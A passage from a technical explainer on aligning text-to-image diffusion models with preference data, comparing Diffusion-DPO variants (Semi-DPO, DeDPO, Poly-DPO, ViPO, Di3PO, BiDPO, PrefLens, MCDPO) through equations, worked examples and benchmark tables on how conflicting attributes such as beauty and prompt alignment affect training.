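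DPO sees only that B won. To follow the effect on each attribute, suppose the model's implicit reward is also a weighted sum, with its own weights $u_k$, which are all zero before tuning. The logit is then $h=\sum_k u_k\,\Delta r_k$, and one training step of size $\eta$ changes each weight by

$$\eta\,\sigma(-h)\,\Delta r_k$$

The first two factors are always positive, so the sign of the change depends only on which image is better on attribute $k$. With a step size of 0.1, the pair has this effect:

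| Attribute | B's score minus A's | Change in weight if B wins | Change in weight if A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | −2 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Aesthetics | +4 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Detail | +1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

After one step towards B, the model gives an image a higher implicit reward for following the prompt less closely. The opposite label would make it give higher rewards to duller, less detailed images. A real network has no separate weight for each attribute, but the update has the same effect because it makes everything about B more likely relative to A, including the misplaced cube.

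"Relative to A" matters here because the model can get worse at reproducing the winner even while the gap between winner and loser grows. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) attributes this to pushing the loser away, which damages the model's reproduction of both images. The method shrinks the loser's part of the update whenever that part would increase the error on the winner. This protects the whole winning image, including the misplaced cube.

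### The theorem

Liu and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about the variance of the training signal. According to *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, PaperNotes' online summary of the paper, the theorem divides the pairs into two sets for a given attribute $k$. The winner is better on $k$ in a share $p_a$ of pairs and worse in a share $p_c$. The ideal update for $k$ always moves towards the image that is better on $k$, while the actual update moves towards the labelled winner. The two updates therefore have the same direction in the first set and opposite directions in the second.

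Let $X$ be the inner product of the two updates, which is positive when they agree and negative when they conflict. If $m_a$ and $m_c$ are the average sizes of $X$ in the two sets, then

$$\text{Var}(X)\ \ge\ p_a\,p_c\,(m_a+m_c)^2$$

This follows because the overall variance is at least as large as the variance between the averages of the two sets, $m_a$ and $-m_c$, which lie $m_a+m_c$ apart.

The theorem assumes that every image has a definite reward on attribute $k$, that both sets contain some pairs, and that the ideal update for $k$ ignores every other attribute. It doesn't assume that any label is mistaken.

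Suppose the winner is worse on aesthetics in 20% of pairs and $X$ always has size 1. Then the average of $X$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and its variance is 0.64, which equals the bound. The standard deviation for a single pair is 0.8, and one pair in five pushes the model the wrong way. But training averages over batches, and the average of $X$ over 128 independent pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.07. The model would move steadily towards more attractive images, at 60% of the speed it could reach without conflicts.

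Variance is also an imperfect measure of harm. If every winner were worse on aesthetics, $p_a$ and the bound would both be zero, although every update would make the images uglier. The average $p_a m_a-p_c m_c$ is more informative, because the attribute declines when this average is negative. That can happen even if conflicts are in the minority, because once the model has learned to favour attractive images, DPO's weighting gives larger updates to pairs with an ugly winner, which increases $m_c$.

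Developers can estimate the conflict rate before training. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026), which studies DPO in general, defines this as the proportion of pairs in which the preferred output scores lower on a separate criterion, such as brevity or safety.

### Whether a trade-off is noise

A label can favour the image that is worse on some attribute for different reasons. The person may have clicked on the wrong image, or may have an unusual taste. Li, Yang and colleagues' *α-DPO* treats both mislabelled pairs and pairs that reflect individual preferences as noise. But someone may also see that the cube is in the wrong place in B and choose B anyway because it is much more beautiful. If most people would do the same, the label correctly records what people want.

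Liu and colleagues count a pair as clean only if its preferences are consistent across all attributes, so they would treat this deliberate choice as noise. In the simplified model with weights $u_k$, that is a mistake. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with true weights $w_k$, the average DPO loss is lowest when the model's weights are proportional to the true ones. Conflicting pairs push some weights down and other pairs push them up, and these effects balance when the weights are in the correct proportions. VisionReward relies on the same fact when it learns its checklist weights from overall choices.

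Like MPO's filter, dropping the conflicting pairs hides this balance, because any set of positive weights correctly predicts the labels of the remaining pairs.

The case for calling trade-offs noise is stronger when a developer wants to improve every attribute without a loss on any of them, or when annotators resolve the same trade-off in different ways.

### Unanimous agreement among five scorers

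Semi-DPO begins with the 851,293 non-tied pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2. Five scorers rate both images in each pair: PickScore, HPSv2, the CLIP score, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. A pair counts as clean only if every scorer gives the human-chosen image the higher score. On their project page, Liu and colleagues report that 176,999 pairs, about 21%, pass. The method sets aside the human labels for the other 674,294.

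It would be wrong to conclude that 79% of the pairs contain a conflict between attributes. Suppose that no pair did, and that each scorer agreed with the human label 70% of the time, independently of the others. The share of pairs that survived would be

$$0.7^5\approx 0.17$$

Ordinary scoring errors would therefore be enough to remove 83% of the pairs. An agreement rate of 73% would give the observed 21%.

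The filter can also let a conflicting pair through. None of the five scorers measures detail separately, so an image with a malformed hand can win unanimously if it is attractive and matches the prompt. VisionReward's dominance filter does check fidelity as a separate attribute.

Liu and colleagues tested how the size of the committee affects the model trained on the clean pairs.

| Committee | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore | MPS |
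|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and aesthetic predictor | 0.417 | 0.267 | 21.099 | 10.399 |
| The same, with HPS | 0.469 | 0.270 | 21.143 | 10.454 |
| The same, with ImageReward | 0.499 | 0.271 | 21.127 | 10.477 |
| The same, with PickScore | 0.563 | 0.273 | 21.153 | 10.554 |

Each new committee member can only remove pairs, so the results improved while the training set shrank. Adding ImageReward to the committee raised the ImageReward score by 0.030, less than half the 0.064 gained from adding PickScore, which suggests that the model isn't simply fitting the latest member's scores. The MPS score also rose at every step, although MPS was never on the committee. However, MPS is built on CLIP, as are most of the scorers that chose the data.

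### Labels from the model itself

A model trained on the clean pairs then labels the rest. At each noise level $t$, Diffusion-DPO gives a logit $h_t$ for one image over the other. Semi-DPO treats the sign of $h_t$ as a vote for one of the images and its absolute value as the model's confidence. A label that a model produces for its own later training is called a pseudo-label.

Because there is a separate logit for each noise level, a pair can have one winner at the high levels, which shape layout, and another at the low levels, which shape detail. Suppose the logits for A over B in the running example are as follows, and the threshold is 0.5 throughout:

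| Noise level | Logit for A over B | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| High | +0.8 | A wins |
| Medium | −0.1 | None |
| Low | −1.2 | B wins |

The model can then learn layout from A and detail from B, which a single label for the whole pair would not allow. This works only to the extent that different attributes form at different noise levels. The number of objects and the composition both form early, so an image that is right on one and wrong on the other still receives a single label for both.

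Semi-DPO divides the noise levels into intervals and gives each its own threshold, because the pseudo-labels are more accurate at some levels than at others. It updates the thresholds in each round. The loss on the unlabelled pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlabelled}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(|h_t^{\text{old}}|>\tau_t\big)\cdot\big(-\log\sigma(h_t^{\text{new}})\big)\Big]$$

where $h_t^{\text{old}}$ comes from the previous round's model, $\tau_t$ is the threshold, and $h_t^{\text{new}}$ is the logit of the model in training for the pseudo-winner over the pseudo-loser. The factor $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 for a confident label and 0 otherwise. Training adds this to the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss on the clean pairs, which is meant to stop the model from drifting as it learns from its own mistakes.

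### What filtering and self-training contribute

The next table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts. The figures for the first three rows come from PaperNotes.

| Model | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.139 | 0.246 | 20.862 | 12.211 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.339 | 0.259 | 21.308 | 12.739 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.690 | 0.284 | 21.454 | 13.016 |
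| Semi-DPO, clean pairs only | 0.569 | 0.269 | 21.493 | 13.039 |
| Semi-DPO, one round of self-training | 0.798 | 0.284 | 21.892 | 13.495 |
| Semi-DPO, two rounds | 0.816 | 0.287 | 21.945 | 13.514 |

Training on a fifth of the pairs beat Diffusion-DPO on every measure. The first round of pseudo-labels then improved the results by about the same amount again, and the second round added little. Some of the later gain could come from extra training rather than better labels.

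Without any filtering, Diffusion-KTO beat the clean-pairs model on ImageReward and HPSv2.1. It marks individual images as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two. Changing the loss function can therefore recover some of the performance that Diffusion-DPO loses on the same data.

Three of these four measures come from scorers on the committee or close relatives of them, so GenEval is a more independent test. Semi-DPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score to 47.31, compared with 43.00 for Diffusion-DPO. The largest gain was in showing two requested objects together, from 39.90 to 49.75. The score for giving each of two objects its own colour rose from 3.75 to 9.25.

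On SDXL, the advantage nearly disappears. Semi-DPO scored 58.41 on GenEval and Diffusion-DPO 58.02, and Diffusion-DPO was better at showing two objects (82.58 against 80.81). T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, gives a mixed picture for the same two models:

| Test | Diffusion-DPO | Semi-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.694 | 0.662 |
| Shape | 0.531 | 0.508 |
| Texture | 0.613 | 0.573 |
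| Position in the picture plane | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| Position in depth | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| Number of objects | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| Complex prompts | 0.353 | 0.373 |

Diffusion-DPO used all the human labels, including those that conflicted with at least one scorer's preference, and it did better on colour, shape and texture. Some of the discarded labels may have reflected a wrong colour or material that a person noticed but a scorer didn't detect. We can't tell from this comparison, because the two models also differ in how they used the remaining pairs.

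### Easy pairs and shared errors

Like MPO's filter, the unanimity rule favours easy pairs. Suppose half the pairs are clear and half are close, and each scorer independently agrees with the label 90% of the time on clear pairs and 60% on close ones. About 59% of the clear pairs would pass but only 8% of the close ones, so clear pairs would make up 88% of the clean set. Self-training brings back some of the close pairs, but its confidence threshold again favours pairs on which the model is already confident.

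The filter is very good at removing careless clicks if the scorers' errors are independent. Suppose one human label in five is wrong and each scorer picks the better image 70% of the time. A wrong label survives only if all five scorers make the same mistake, so about one in 280 of the labels kept as clean would be wrong. If the five scorers always voted together, the filter would be no better than a single scorer, and nearly one clean label in ten would be wrong.

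Real scorers lie somewhere between these extremes. PickScore was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic choices, so it may agree with a label partly because that label was in its training data.

People and scorers can also share a bias. If an attractive face leads a person to overlook a missing object, and the scorers share that bias, all six agree and the pair enters the clean set. Self-training cannot detect this error because the clean pairs reinforce it, and the model then repeats it in the pairs it labels.

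### Correcting machine labels with a human sample: Debiased DPO

Debiased DPO (DeDPO), which Pham and colleagues published in February 2026, instead treats human labels as the truth and assumes that there are too few of them. A vision-language model labels all the pairs cheaply, and a small random sample with human labels shows how biased the model's labels are relative to people's.

Pham and colleagues found that their main machine judge, Qwen2.5-VL, tended to favour a coherent scene and a consistent style, while people gave more weight to photographic realism, even when the image missed some style details in the prompt. Adding more machine labels doesn't reduce the error that comes from weighing attributes differently from people.

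The correction adjusts the judge's overall rate by its error on a human-labelled sample. Suppose the judge picks the more realistic image in 40% of all pairs. In the human-labelled sample, the judge also picks it 40% of the time, but people pick it 80% of the time. Adding the 40-point difference to the judge's overall rate gives 80%, which is the right answer.

DeDPO does the same with losses. Let $\ell(z)$ be the loss on a pair with human label $z$, and $\ell(\hat z)$ the loss with machine label $\hat z$. With $n_l$ human-labelled pairs and $n_u$ others,

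$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeDPO}}=\frac{1}{n_l+n_u}\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(\hat z)+\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(z)-\ell(\hat z)\big]$$

The first term uses machine labels on every pair. On average, the second term adds exactly the difference between human and machine labels, so the expected loss is the same as if people had labelled every pair. This holds however bad the machine judge is, as long as the human-labelled pairs are a random sample. A better judge reduces the random error.

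The human-labelled pairs must not be chosen for their agreement with the machine labels. Semi-DPO's clean pairs are those where every scorer matches the human label, so $\ell(z)-\ell(\hat z)$ would be zero on every pair, and so would the correction.

The same loss can be written with a single adjusted label for each human-labelled pair:

$$\hat z+\frac{n_l+n_u}{n_l}\,(z-\hat z)$$

If the person and the machine agree, the label doesn't change. If the person chose the second image ($z=1$) and the machine chose the first ($\hat z=0$), the adjusted label depends on the share of pairs that people labelled. It would be 4 if they labelled a quarter of the pairs. In the actual training, half of each batch has human labels, so the factor is 2 and the adjusted label is 2. At the start of tuning, the push on the logit is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, three times as strong as for an ordinary label of 1. The push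 never falls below 1, however large the logit becomes. A person who carelessly picks the wrong image when the machine label is correct therefore has an unusually large effect on training.

### DeDPO's results

The team took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, kept the human labels for 1,250 and had Qwen2.5-VL label the other 3,750. Its labels matched the human ones on about 83% of those pairs. The last column shows how often a model's image had the highest ImageReward score among the compared methods.

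| Model and training labels | PickScore | HPSv3 | Ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, 1,250 human | 21.76 | 4.99 | 15.99 |
| SD 1.5, human and machine, uncorrected | 21.71 | 5.07 | 19.42 |
| SD 1.5, human and machine, DeDPO | 21.91 | 5.19 | 22.37 |
| SD 1.5, 5,000 human | 21.88 | 5.15 | 26.90 |
| SDXL, 1,250 human | 22.57 | 6.53 | 18.69 |
| SDXL, human and machine, uncorrected | 22.61 | 6.71 | 19.61 |
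| SDXL, human and machine, DeDPO | 22.83 | 6.99 | 21.94 |
| SDXL, 5,000 human | 22.84 | 7.01 | 22.18 |

With the correction, 1,250 human labels did nearly as well as 5,000 on most of these measures. Adding machine labels without the correction slightly lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore. On a similar set from HPDv2, where the judge agreed with people about 93% of the time, there was less bias to remove and the correction raised PickScore by only 0.02 to 0.03.

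The 5,000 pairs were those PickScore ranked highest, so they too were probably easier than average. PickScore was also one of the measures. Pham and colleagues report that DeDPO still outperformed uncorrected training on a random, unfiltered set.

About 20 people also compared the images without knowing which model made them. Excluding ties, they preferred DeDPO to uncorrected training in 57.3% of comparisons on visual quality and 54.1% on general preference. On following the prompt, they preferred DeDPO in 53.4%, but nearly half the comparisons were tied and the difference was not statistically significant. They still slightly preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO on general preference, at 54.0%.

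In one of the team's tests, which is directly relevant to Semi-DPO, the model in training supplied the machine labels itself. Without the correction, it reached a PickScore of 21.79, higher than with any other source of labels. The correction raised the score only to 21.84, compared with 21.91 when Qwen2.5-VL supplied the labels. A model that has fitted the human-labelled pairs agrees with them almost perfectly, so its errors on the other pairs no longer show up in the sample. An outside judge avoids this problem because it has not learned from those labels.

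DeDPO corrects how often the training labels favour beauty over alignment, so that the rate matches people's own choices. It doesn't remove conflicts between attributes. Its target is still one overall human label per pair, so a person's choice of B over A still teaches the model to tolerate a misplaced cube.

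## Changing the loss or the pairs: ViPO and Di3PO

Semi-DPO and DeDPO adjust the labels. A developer can instead keep the labels and change how much each pair affects training, or build image pairs in which attributes are less likely to conflict. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) try both in *ViPO*. Their loss, Poly-DPO, is for noisy data, and their dataset, ViPO-Image-1M, is meant to make such a loss unnecessary.

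### An extra term in the loss

Let $p=\sigma(h)$ be the model's probability that the labelled winner is the better image, where $h$ is the Diffusion-DPO logit. Poly-DPO adds one term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Poly-DPO}}=-\log p+\alpha(1-p)$$

The idea comes from writing $-\log p$ as the series $(1-p)+\tfrac12(1-p)^2+\dots$ and changing the weight of the first term from 1 to $1+\alpha$. The gradient with respect to the logit then has magnitude $(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$, compared with $1-p$ under DPO.

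| Probability of the labelled winner | DPO (α = 0) | α = 8 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.18 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.003 |

The relative sizes within a column matter most, because common optimizers largely cancel a uniform increase. In DPO, the push on a pair that the model confidently orders against the label (0.05) is almost twice the push on an undecided pair (0.50). With α = 8, the push on the confidently misordered pair is only about half the push on the undecided one. In the worked example at the start, flipping the label made a pair's push 4.5 times as large. With α = 8 the factor is only 1.5, so a careless label has less influence.

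A positive α also changes what the model learns when people disagree. Suppose three in four labels on similar pairs favour beauty over alignment. DPO's average loss is lowest when the model gives beauty a probability of 0.75, but with α = 8 it is lowest at 0.95. The extra term exaggerates the more common choice, which helps if the minority labels are mistakes but distorts the balance if they reflect what a quarter of people want.

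A negative α weakens the training signal from pairs that the model already ranks confidently. To test this setting, Li and colleagues gave each winner a loser taken from another prompt, which made the pairs trivial to tell apart. Ordinary DPO soon became overconfident on these pairs, and a negative α gave better results.

### Poly-DPO on Pick-a-Pic

Li and colleagues tried ten values of α from −1 to 10 on Pick-a-Pic v2, and 8 worked best. The table compares GenEval scores after training on that dataset.

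| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.34 | 55.63 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 43.00 | 58.02 |
| Semi-DPO | 47.31 | 58.41 |
| Poly-DPO | 49.87 | 60.34 |

Poly-DPO beats Semi-DPO here with two extra lines of code and no scorers. On SDXL, it scored 31.00 for giving each of two objects the right colour, compared with 18.50 for Diffusion-DPO, though its counting score was lower (46.25 against 49.06). Semi-DPO did better on ImageReward with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.816 against 0.716 on the HPDv2 prompts), but Semi-DPO's training pairs were chosen partly using ImageReward.

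The team chose α using 1,200 prompts from the same collections as the scorer-based tests, so the scores on those tests may be slightly inflated. GenEval was not among the collections.

### Estimating how many people would agree: SmPO-Diffusion

Poly-DPO judges a pair by the model's own confidence. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, use a scorer instead. Their method, SmPO-Diffusion, discards the human label, makes the image with the higher PickScore the winner, and estimates the share $q$ of people who would agree:

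$$q=\sigma(r'_w-r'_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\gamma(2q-1)\,h\big)$$

Here $r'$ is PickScore, rescaled so that its range over the dataset has length 1, and $\gamma$ is 10. If the two images score the same, $q$ is 0.5, the logit is multiplied by zero and the pair has no effect. A gap of a fifth of the range gives $q=0.55$, and the pair then has the same strength as in ordinary DPO. Even the widest possible gap gives only $q=0.73$, so $q$ is a rescaled score gap, not a forecast of votes. Using a vote share as a soft label would give the logit a finite target, but SmPO-Diffusion multiplies the logit by a constant, so any pair with a clear winner keeps pushing the logit upwards.

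Diffusion-DPO adds random noise to a finished image. The second part of SmPO-Diffusion replaces this by running the sampler backwards to estimate the noisy states from which the model would have produced that image. These backward steps account for most of the improvement. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they raised ImageReward from 0.195 with Diffusion-DPO to 0.778, and adding the smoothed labels raised it to 0.885. No run used hard PickScore labels, so even the second gain could come from replacing the human labels rather than from smoothing them.

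Smoothing also preserves the scorer's weighting of attributes. When Lu and colleagues replaced PickScore with an aesthetic predictor, the aesthetic score rose from 5.831 to 5.958 and the CLIP score fell from 37.19 to 36.16.

### A million pairs in five categories

ViPO-Image-1M has 200,000 pairs of 1024-pixel images for each of five attributes. Each pair has a label for only one attribute, so no judge has to weigh beauty against alignment.

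| Attribute | Where the two images come from | How the pair gets its label |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | One model, Seedream 3.0, given the correct caption and an altered one | The correct caption's image wins |
| Text rendering | Two of four models that can draw text | A text reader checks the spelling; if both images pass or both fail, a vision-language model decides |
| Human quality | An image from various models and one from Seedream 3.0 | One vision-language model decides |
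| Composition | Seedream 3.0 and Qwen-Image, HiDream or Midjourney | Majority of three vision-language models |
| Aesthetics | An existing image from a public collection and one from Seedream 3.0 | Majority of three vision-language models |

For the alignment pairs, a vision-language model took a source image as input and changed one, two or three of 25 properties in its caption, such as lighting, quantity or pose. In 70% of cases, it changed only one.

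The image that wins on composition may have worse hands, so labeling a pair for one attribute doesn't prevent a conflict on the others. Only the alignment pairs were designed to limit other differences. Seedream 3.0 supplies one image in every aesthetics, composition and human-quality pair. If the judges usually preferred Seedream's image, training on those pairs partly teaches a model to imitate Seedream.

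To check the labels, 18 people judged 40 image pairs per attribute. The automatic labels matched the majority judgment on 84.0% of image pairs, and on 95.0% for aesthetics. Li and colleagues report that individual annotators matched the majority less often, at 74.9%. Elsewhere they give an average of 87.2% for annotators over images and videos together, which would make people more reliable than the automatic labels, but they do not explain the difference.

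### What happens to Poly-DPO on clean data

On ViPO-Image-1M, varying α from −1 to 1 made no significant difference with either Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, so Poly-DPO no longer had an advantage over Diffusion-DPO. Li and colleagues therefore set α to 0 for all their main runs on this dataset, which makes the two methods identical.

The ViPO paper takes this as evidence that the dataset is good, but it is better evidence that the labels are consistent. If a judge always favours saturated colours, its labels seldom contradict each other and the extra term has little to discount, even if people disagree with the judge. The dataset was also not the only difference between the runs, since those on ViPO began from a model already fine-tuned on the winning images, while those on Pick-a-Pic began from the original model.

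That fine-tuning step contributes a lot. It uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss on winners alone. The next table shows the effects of the two steps separately for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Training on ViPO-Image-1M | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 25.0 |
| DPO only | 0.64 | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuning on winners only | 0.84 | 29.0 |
| Both | 1.02 | 29.7 |

DPO alone gained 0.46 on ImageReward and 1.4 on HPSv2.1. Poly-DPO on the noisy Pick-a-Pic pairs gained more, between 0.54 and 0.66 on ImageReward and between 2.7 and 4.3 on HPSv2.1, depending on the test prompts. So for this older model, most of the new dataset's benefit comes from copying better images. With both steps, the GenEval score reached 54 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 63 for SDXL, above Poly-DPO's results on Pick-a-Pic.

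Preference training mattered more for newer models:

| Model | Aesthetics (DeQA) | Alignment (DPG-Bench) | Text (word accuracy) | Human anatomy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 4.27 | 84.24 | 0.438 | 73.25 |
| Fine-tuned on winners | 4.31 | 84.24 | 0.589 | 77.50 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 4.31 | 87.71 | 0.700 | 85.25 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.37 | 83.84 | 0.488 | 80.00 |
| Fine-tuned on winners | 4.32 | 83.59 | 0.213 | 81.75 |
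| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 4.40 | 87.31 | 0.686 | 88.75 |

Fine-tuning cut FLUX's accuracy at drawing words by more than half, and DPO restored it. The team also ran DPO on one attribute's pairs at a time, starting from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5. Training on aesthetics pairs lowered word accuracy from 0.589 to 0.567, as one would expect if some winning images had worse text. The alignment pairs, which had the narrowest differences, raised it to 0.668, compared with 0.634 for the text-rendering pairs, whose images could differ in everything else.

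### Two images with the same background: Di3PO

Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026), in *Di3PO*, narrow the difference much further. They want a model to spell words correctly, so they make pairs in which the spelling is meant to be the only difference:

1. A program takes a word and changes 20% of its characters, for example "TASTE" to "TASTN".
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 describes a background.
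3. Imagen 3 draws one wide picture with two panels, or diptych, with the same background in both, the correct word on the left and the misspelling on the right.
4. A program finds the border and splits the picture. The left half becomes the winner.
5. Gemini checks that the backgrounds match and the words differ slightly. A pair passes only if Gemini's confidence is above 70 out of 100.

The benefit follows from the Diffusion-DPO loss, which subtracts the loser's error from the winner's. If both images get the same noise, their backgrounds remain identical. The model then makes nearly the same errors on both backgrounds, so their contributions to the update nearly cancel, and most of the remaining update comes from the letters.

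Reddy and colleagues trained SDXL on just 300 pairs and used a text reader to check the images it generated from 2,000 new prompts. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words requested.

| Training of SDXL | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.722 |
| Fine-tuning on the winners | 0.721 |
| DPO, backgrounds differ | 0.745 |
| DPO, backgrounds match (Di3PO) | 0.646 |

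Training on ordinary pairs made spelling slightly worse, so the improvement seems to come from matching the backgrounds. On Stable Diffusion 3, the error rate fell from 0.676 to 0.576, but the tuned model still gets most words wrong. All these measures concern text, so they do not show whether beauty or alignment changed.

The filter instructs Gemini to check whether the two words differ, but not whether the left one is correct. If Imagen put the misspelling on the left, the pair could pass with its label reversed.

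### Editing one element of the composition

*Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) edits finished images to make pairs for colours, shapes and numbers of objects. FLUX.1-dev generates an image, and a vision-language model writes a new caption describing what it actually contains. The vision-language model then changes one element of the caption, such as "red ball" to "yellow ball", and an image editor makes the same change in the image. When there are two objects, some edits swap their properties. Because spatial relations are hard to edit, a separate generator draws both images for those pairs from two planned layouts.

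A vision-language model then answers questions about each image, and the team discards images whose answers don't match the caption. The resulting dataset, BiComp, has 57,474 original images and 94,502 edited ones.

Each image in a pair is right for its own caption, so neither is better in itself. The training method, BiDPO, therefore shows the model one image with both captions and trains it to predict the noise better with the correct caption, then does the same for the other image. Errors outside the edited region count half as much, except when the edit changes number or position.

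| Training of SDXL | GenEval, overall | Two objects | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| DPO on the image pairs | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| BiDPO, no region weights | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| BiDPO | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Training on these carefully matched pairs with ordinary DPO made the model much worse at counting. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop. The edits may have mostly added objects or mostly removed them, in which case always treating the original as the winner would have taught the model to shift the count the other way. BiDPO treats each image as correct for its own caption, which would cancel such a bias. On T2I-CompBench, BiDPO raised the colour score from 58.90 to 79.35, but the spatial score only from 21.23 to 23.41.

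### Damaged copies of a preferred image: PrefLens

PrefLens, the method in *Seeing Through Preferences*, makes 100 damaged copies of an image that people preferred. Each copy combines 3 to 11 random operations, such as blurring, colour shifts, warping or erasing a patch. The original and each copy therefore differ in several attributes, but the original should be at least as good on all of them, much as in MPO's pairs.

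The filter plots every copy by its ImageReward score and its aesthetic score. It drops copies less than 0.5 from the original, groups the rest into clusters and picks copies that lie far apart within each cluster. The threshold applies to distance in any direction, so a copy that scores higher than the original could still enter the data as a loser.

Starting from 7,459 human-labelled pairs, the team trained models with Diffusion-DPO and compared them with the untuned models on five scorers. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the PrefLens version of SDXL won 73.7% of comparisons on average. The version trained on the original human pairs won 47.3%, and a version trained on randomly chosen damaged copies won 65.8%. The team had used two of the five scorers to select the copies, but the gains also appeared on the other three. Three annotators also ranked images from untuned SDXL, the PrefLens version and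 the human-pairs version on Pick-a-Pic prompts. They put the PrefLens image first 60.3% of the time and the human-pairs image first 20.0% of the time.

A fixed list of operations limits what the model can learn. It trains on many blurred and warped losing images, but no operation puts a cube in the wrong place. *Seeing Through Preferences* suggests basing future operations on the mistakes a model makes.

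### Why these pairs cannot teach a trade-off

When two images differ in only one attribute, the same image wins under any set of positive weights, as with the pairs that pass MPO's filter. Moving the cube in image B to the right place gives image C, which raises alignment from 6 to 8 and changes nothing else. Similarly, an edit could make A more attractive and raise its aesthetics score from 5 to 9. Neither pair helps the model choose between A and B.

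Human votes on such pairs could supply the missing information. Suppose 90% of people chose C over B but only 70% chose the prettier version of A over the original. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gaps would be $\ln 9\approx 2.20$ for 2 points of alignment and $\ln(7/3)\approx 0.85$ for 4 points of aesthetics. This gives 1.10 per point of alignment and 0.21 per point of aesthetics, so a point of alignment would matter about five times as much. But these methods set the winner when they construct each pair, so they give minor and important improvements the same label.

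The trained model will still strike some balance between attributes, and the mix of pairs helps to set it. BiComp has 46,006 edited images for colour and 3,647 for actions and other non-spatial relations, while ViPO-Image-1M has the same number of pairs for every attribute. These proportions act as weights, although nobody chose them by asking how much of one attribute users would give up for another. Li and colleagues leave it to future work to model such trade-offs explicitly, such as putting correct text ahead of beauty.

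## Training on the separate judgments: MCDPO and CPO

All the methods so far train on one winner per pair, and those that avoid conflicting pairs either drop them or build pairs without conflicts. A developer can instead give the separate judgments to the model. Multi-reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO), published by Jang and colleagues in December 2025 and since revised, does this by giving the model each pair's outcome vector as an extra input alongside the prompt during training. A conflicting pair then serves as an example of "better looking, less faithful" instead of rewarding unfaithful images in general.

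### The outcome vector as an input

Each entry in the vector is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. In the cube-and-sphere pair, image A wins on alignment but loses on aesthetics and detail, so its vector against image B is (+1, −1, −1), and B's vector against A is (−1, +1, +1). Training makes the model more likely to generate A when given the first vector and B when given the second.

The implicit reward now depends on the vector $\gamma$:

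$$r_\theta(x,c,\gamma)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c,\gamma)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}$$

The reference model sees only the prompt. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MC}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x^w,c,\gamma^{wl})-r_\theta(x^l,c,\gamma^{wl})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x^l,c,\gamma^{lw})-r_\theta(x^w,c,\gamma^{lw})\big)$$

where $\gamma^{wl}$ lists the winner's results against the loser and $\gamma^{lw}$ is the same list with the signs reversed. The first term is the DPO loss with the extra input, and the second is its mirror image, with the loser in the winner's place. An earlier version of the paper put both differences inside a single logistic function.

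Swapping $x^w$ and $x^l$ only exchanges the two terms, so the total stays the same. The overall label therefore matters only as one entry in the vector and no longer determines which image training favours.

Jang and colleagues use a vector with five entries: the person's choice in Pick-a-Pic v2 and the results from PickScore, HPSv2, the CLIP score and an aesthetic predictor. Three of the five concern overall preference and none concerns detail alone, so the entries match separate attributes less neatly than those in the example.

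The vector enters the model as words such as "win tie", which the text encoder turns into numbers. A copy of the model's cross-attention units passes these numbers into each denoising step. For entries such as alignment, whose meaning depends on the picture and the prompt, a small extra module first combines the words with both. The team first trains only these new parts by ordinary fine-tuning, then trains the whole model with the loss above. Skipping the first stage cut the average win rate against the original model from about 81% to 60.5%.

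### Why one attribute can take over

In theory, the model should learn a separate reward for each attribute and multiply each by its entry in the vector. In the running example, image B leads by an average of 1 point, which gives it a 73% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model. The signs in B's vector change A's 2-point lead on alignment from −2 to +2, so the average rises to (2 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2.33 and the probability to 91%. Jang and colleagues point out that this probability can never be lower than the ordinary one. But it isn't a better prediction of which image wins, because the vector already contains the results.

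For the same reason, a model can satisfy the loss without learning every attribute. Suppose it learns to score only aesthetics, and multiplies each image's score by the vector's aesthetics entry. A correctly ranks higher with A's vector (−5 to −9), and B correctly ranks higher with B's vector (9 to 5). This shortcut works on every pair without a tie on aesthetics, and it doesn't require the model to detect the cube.

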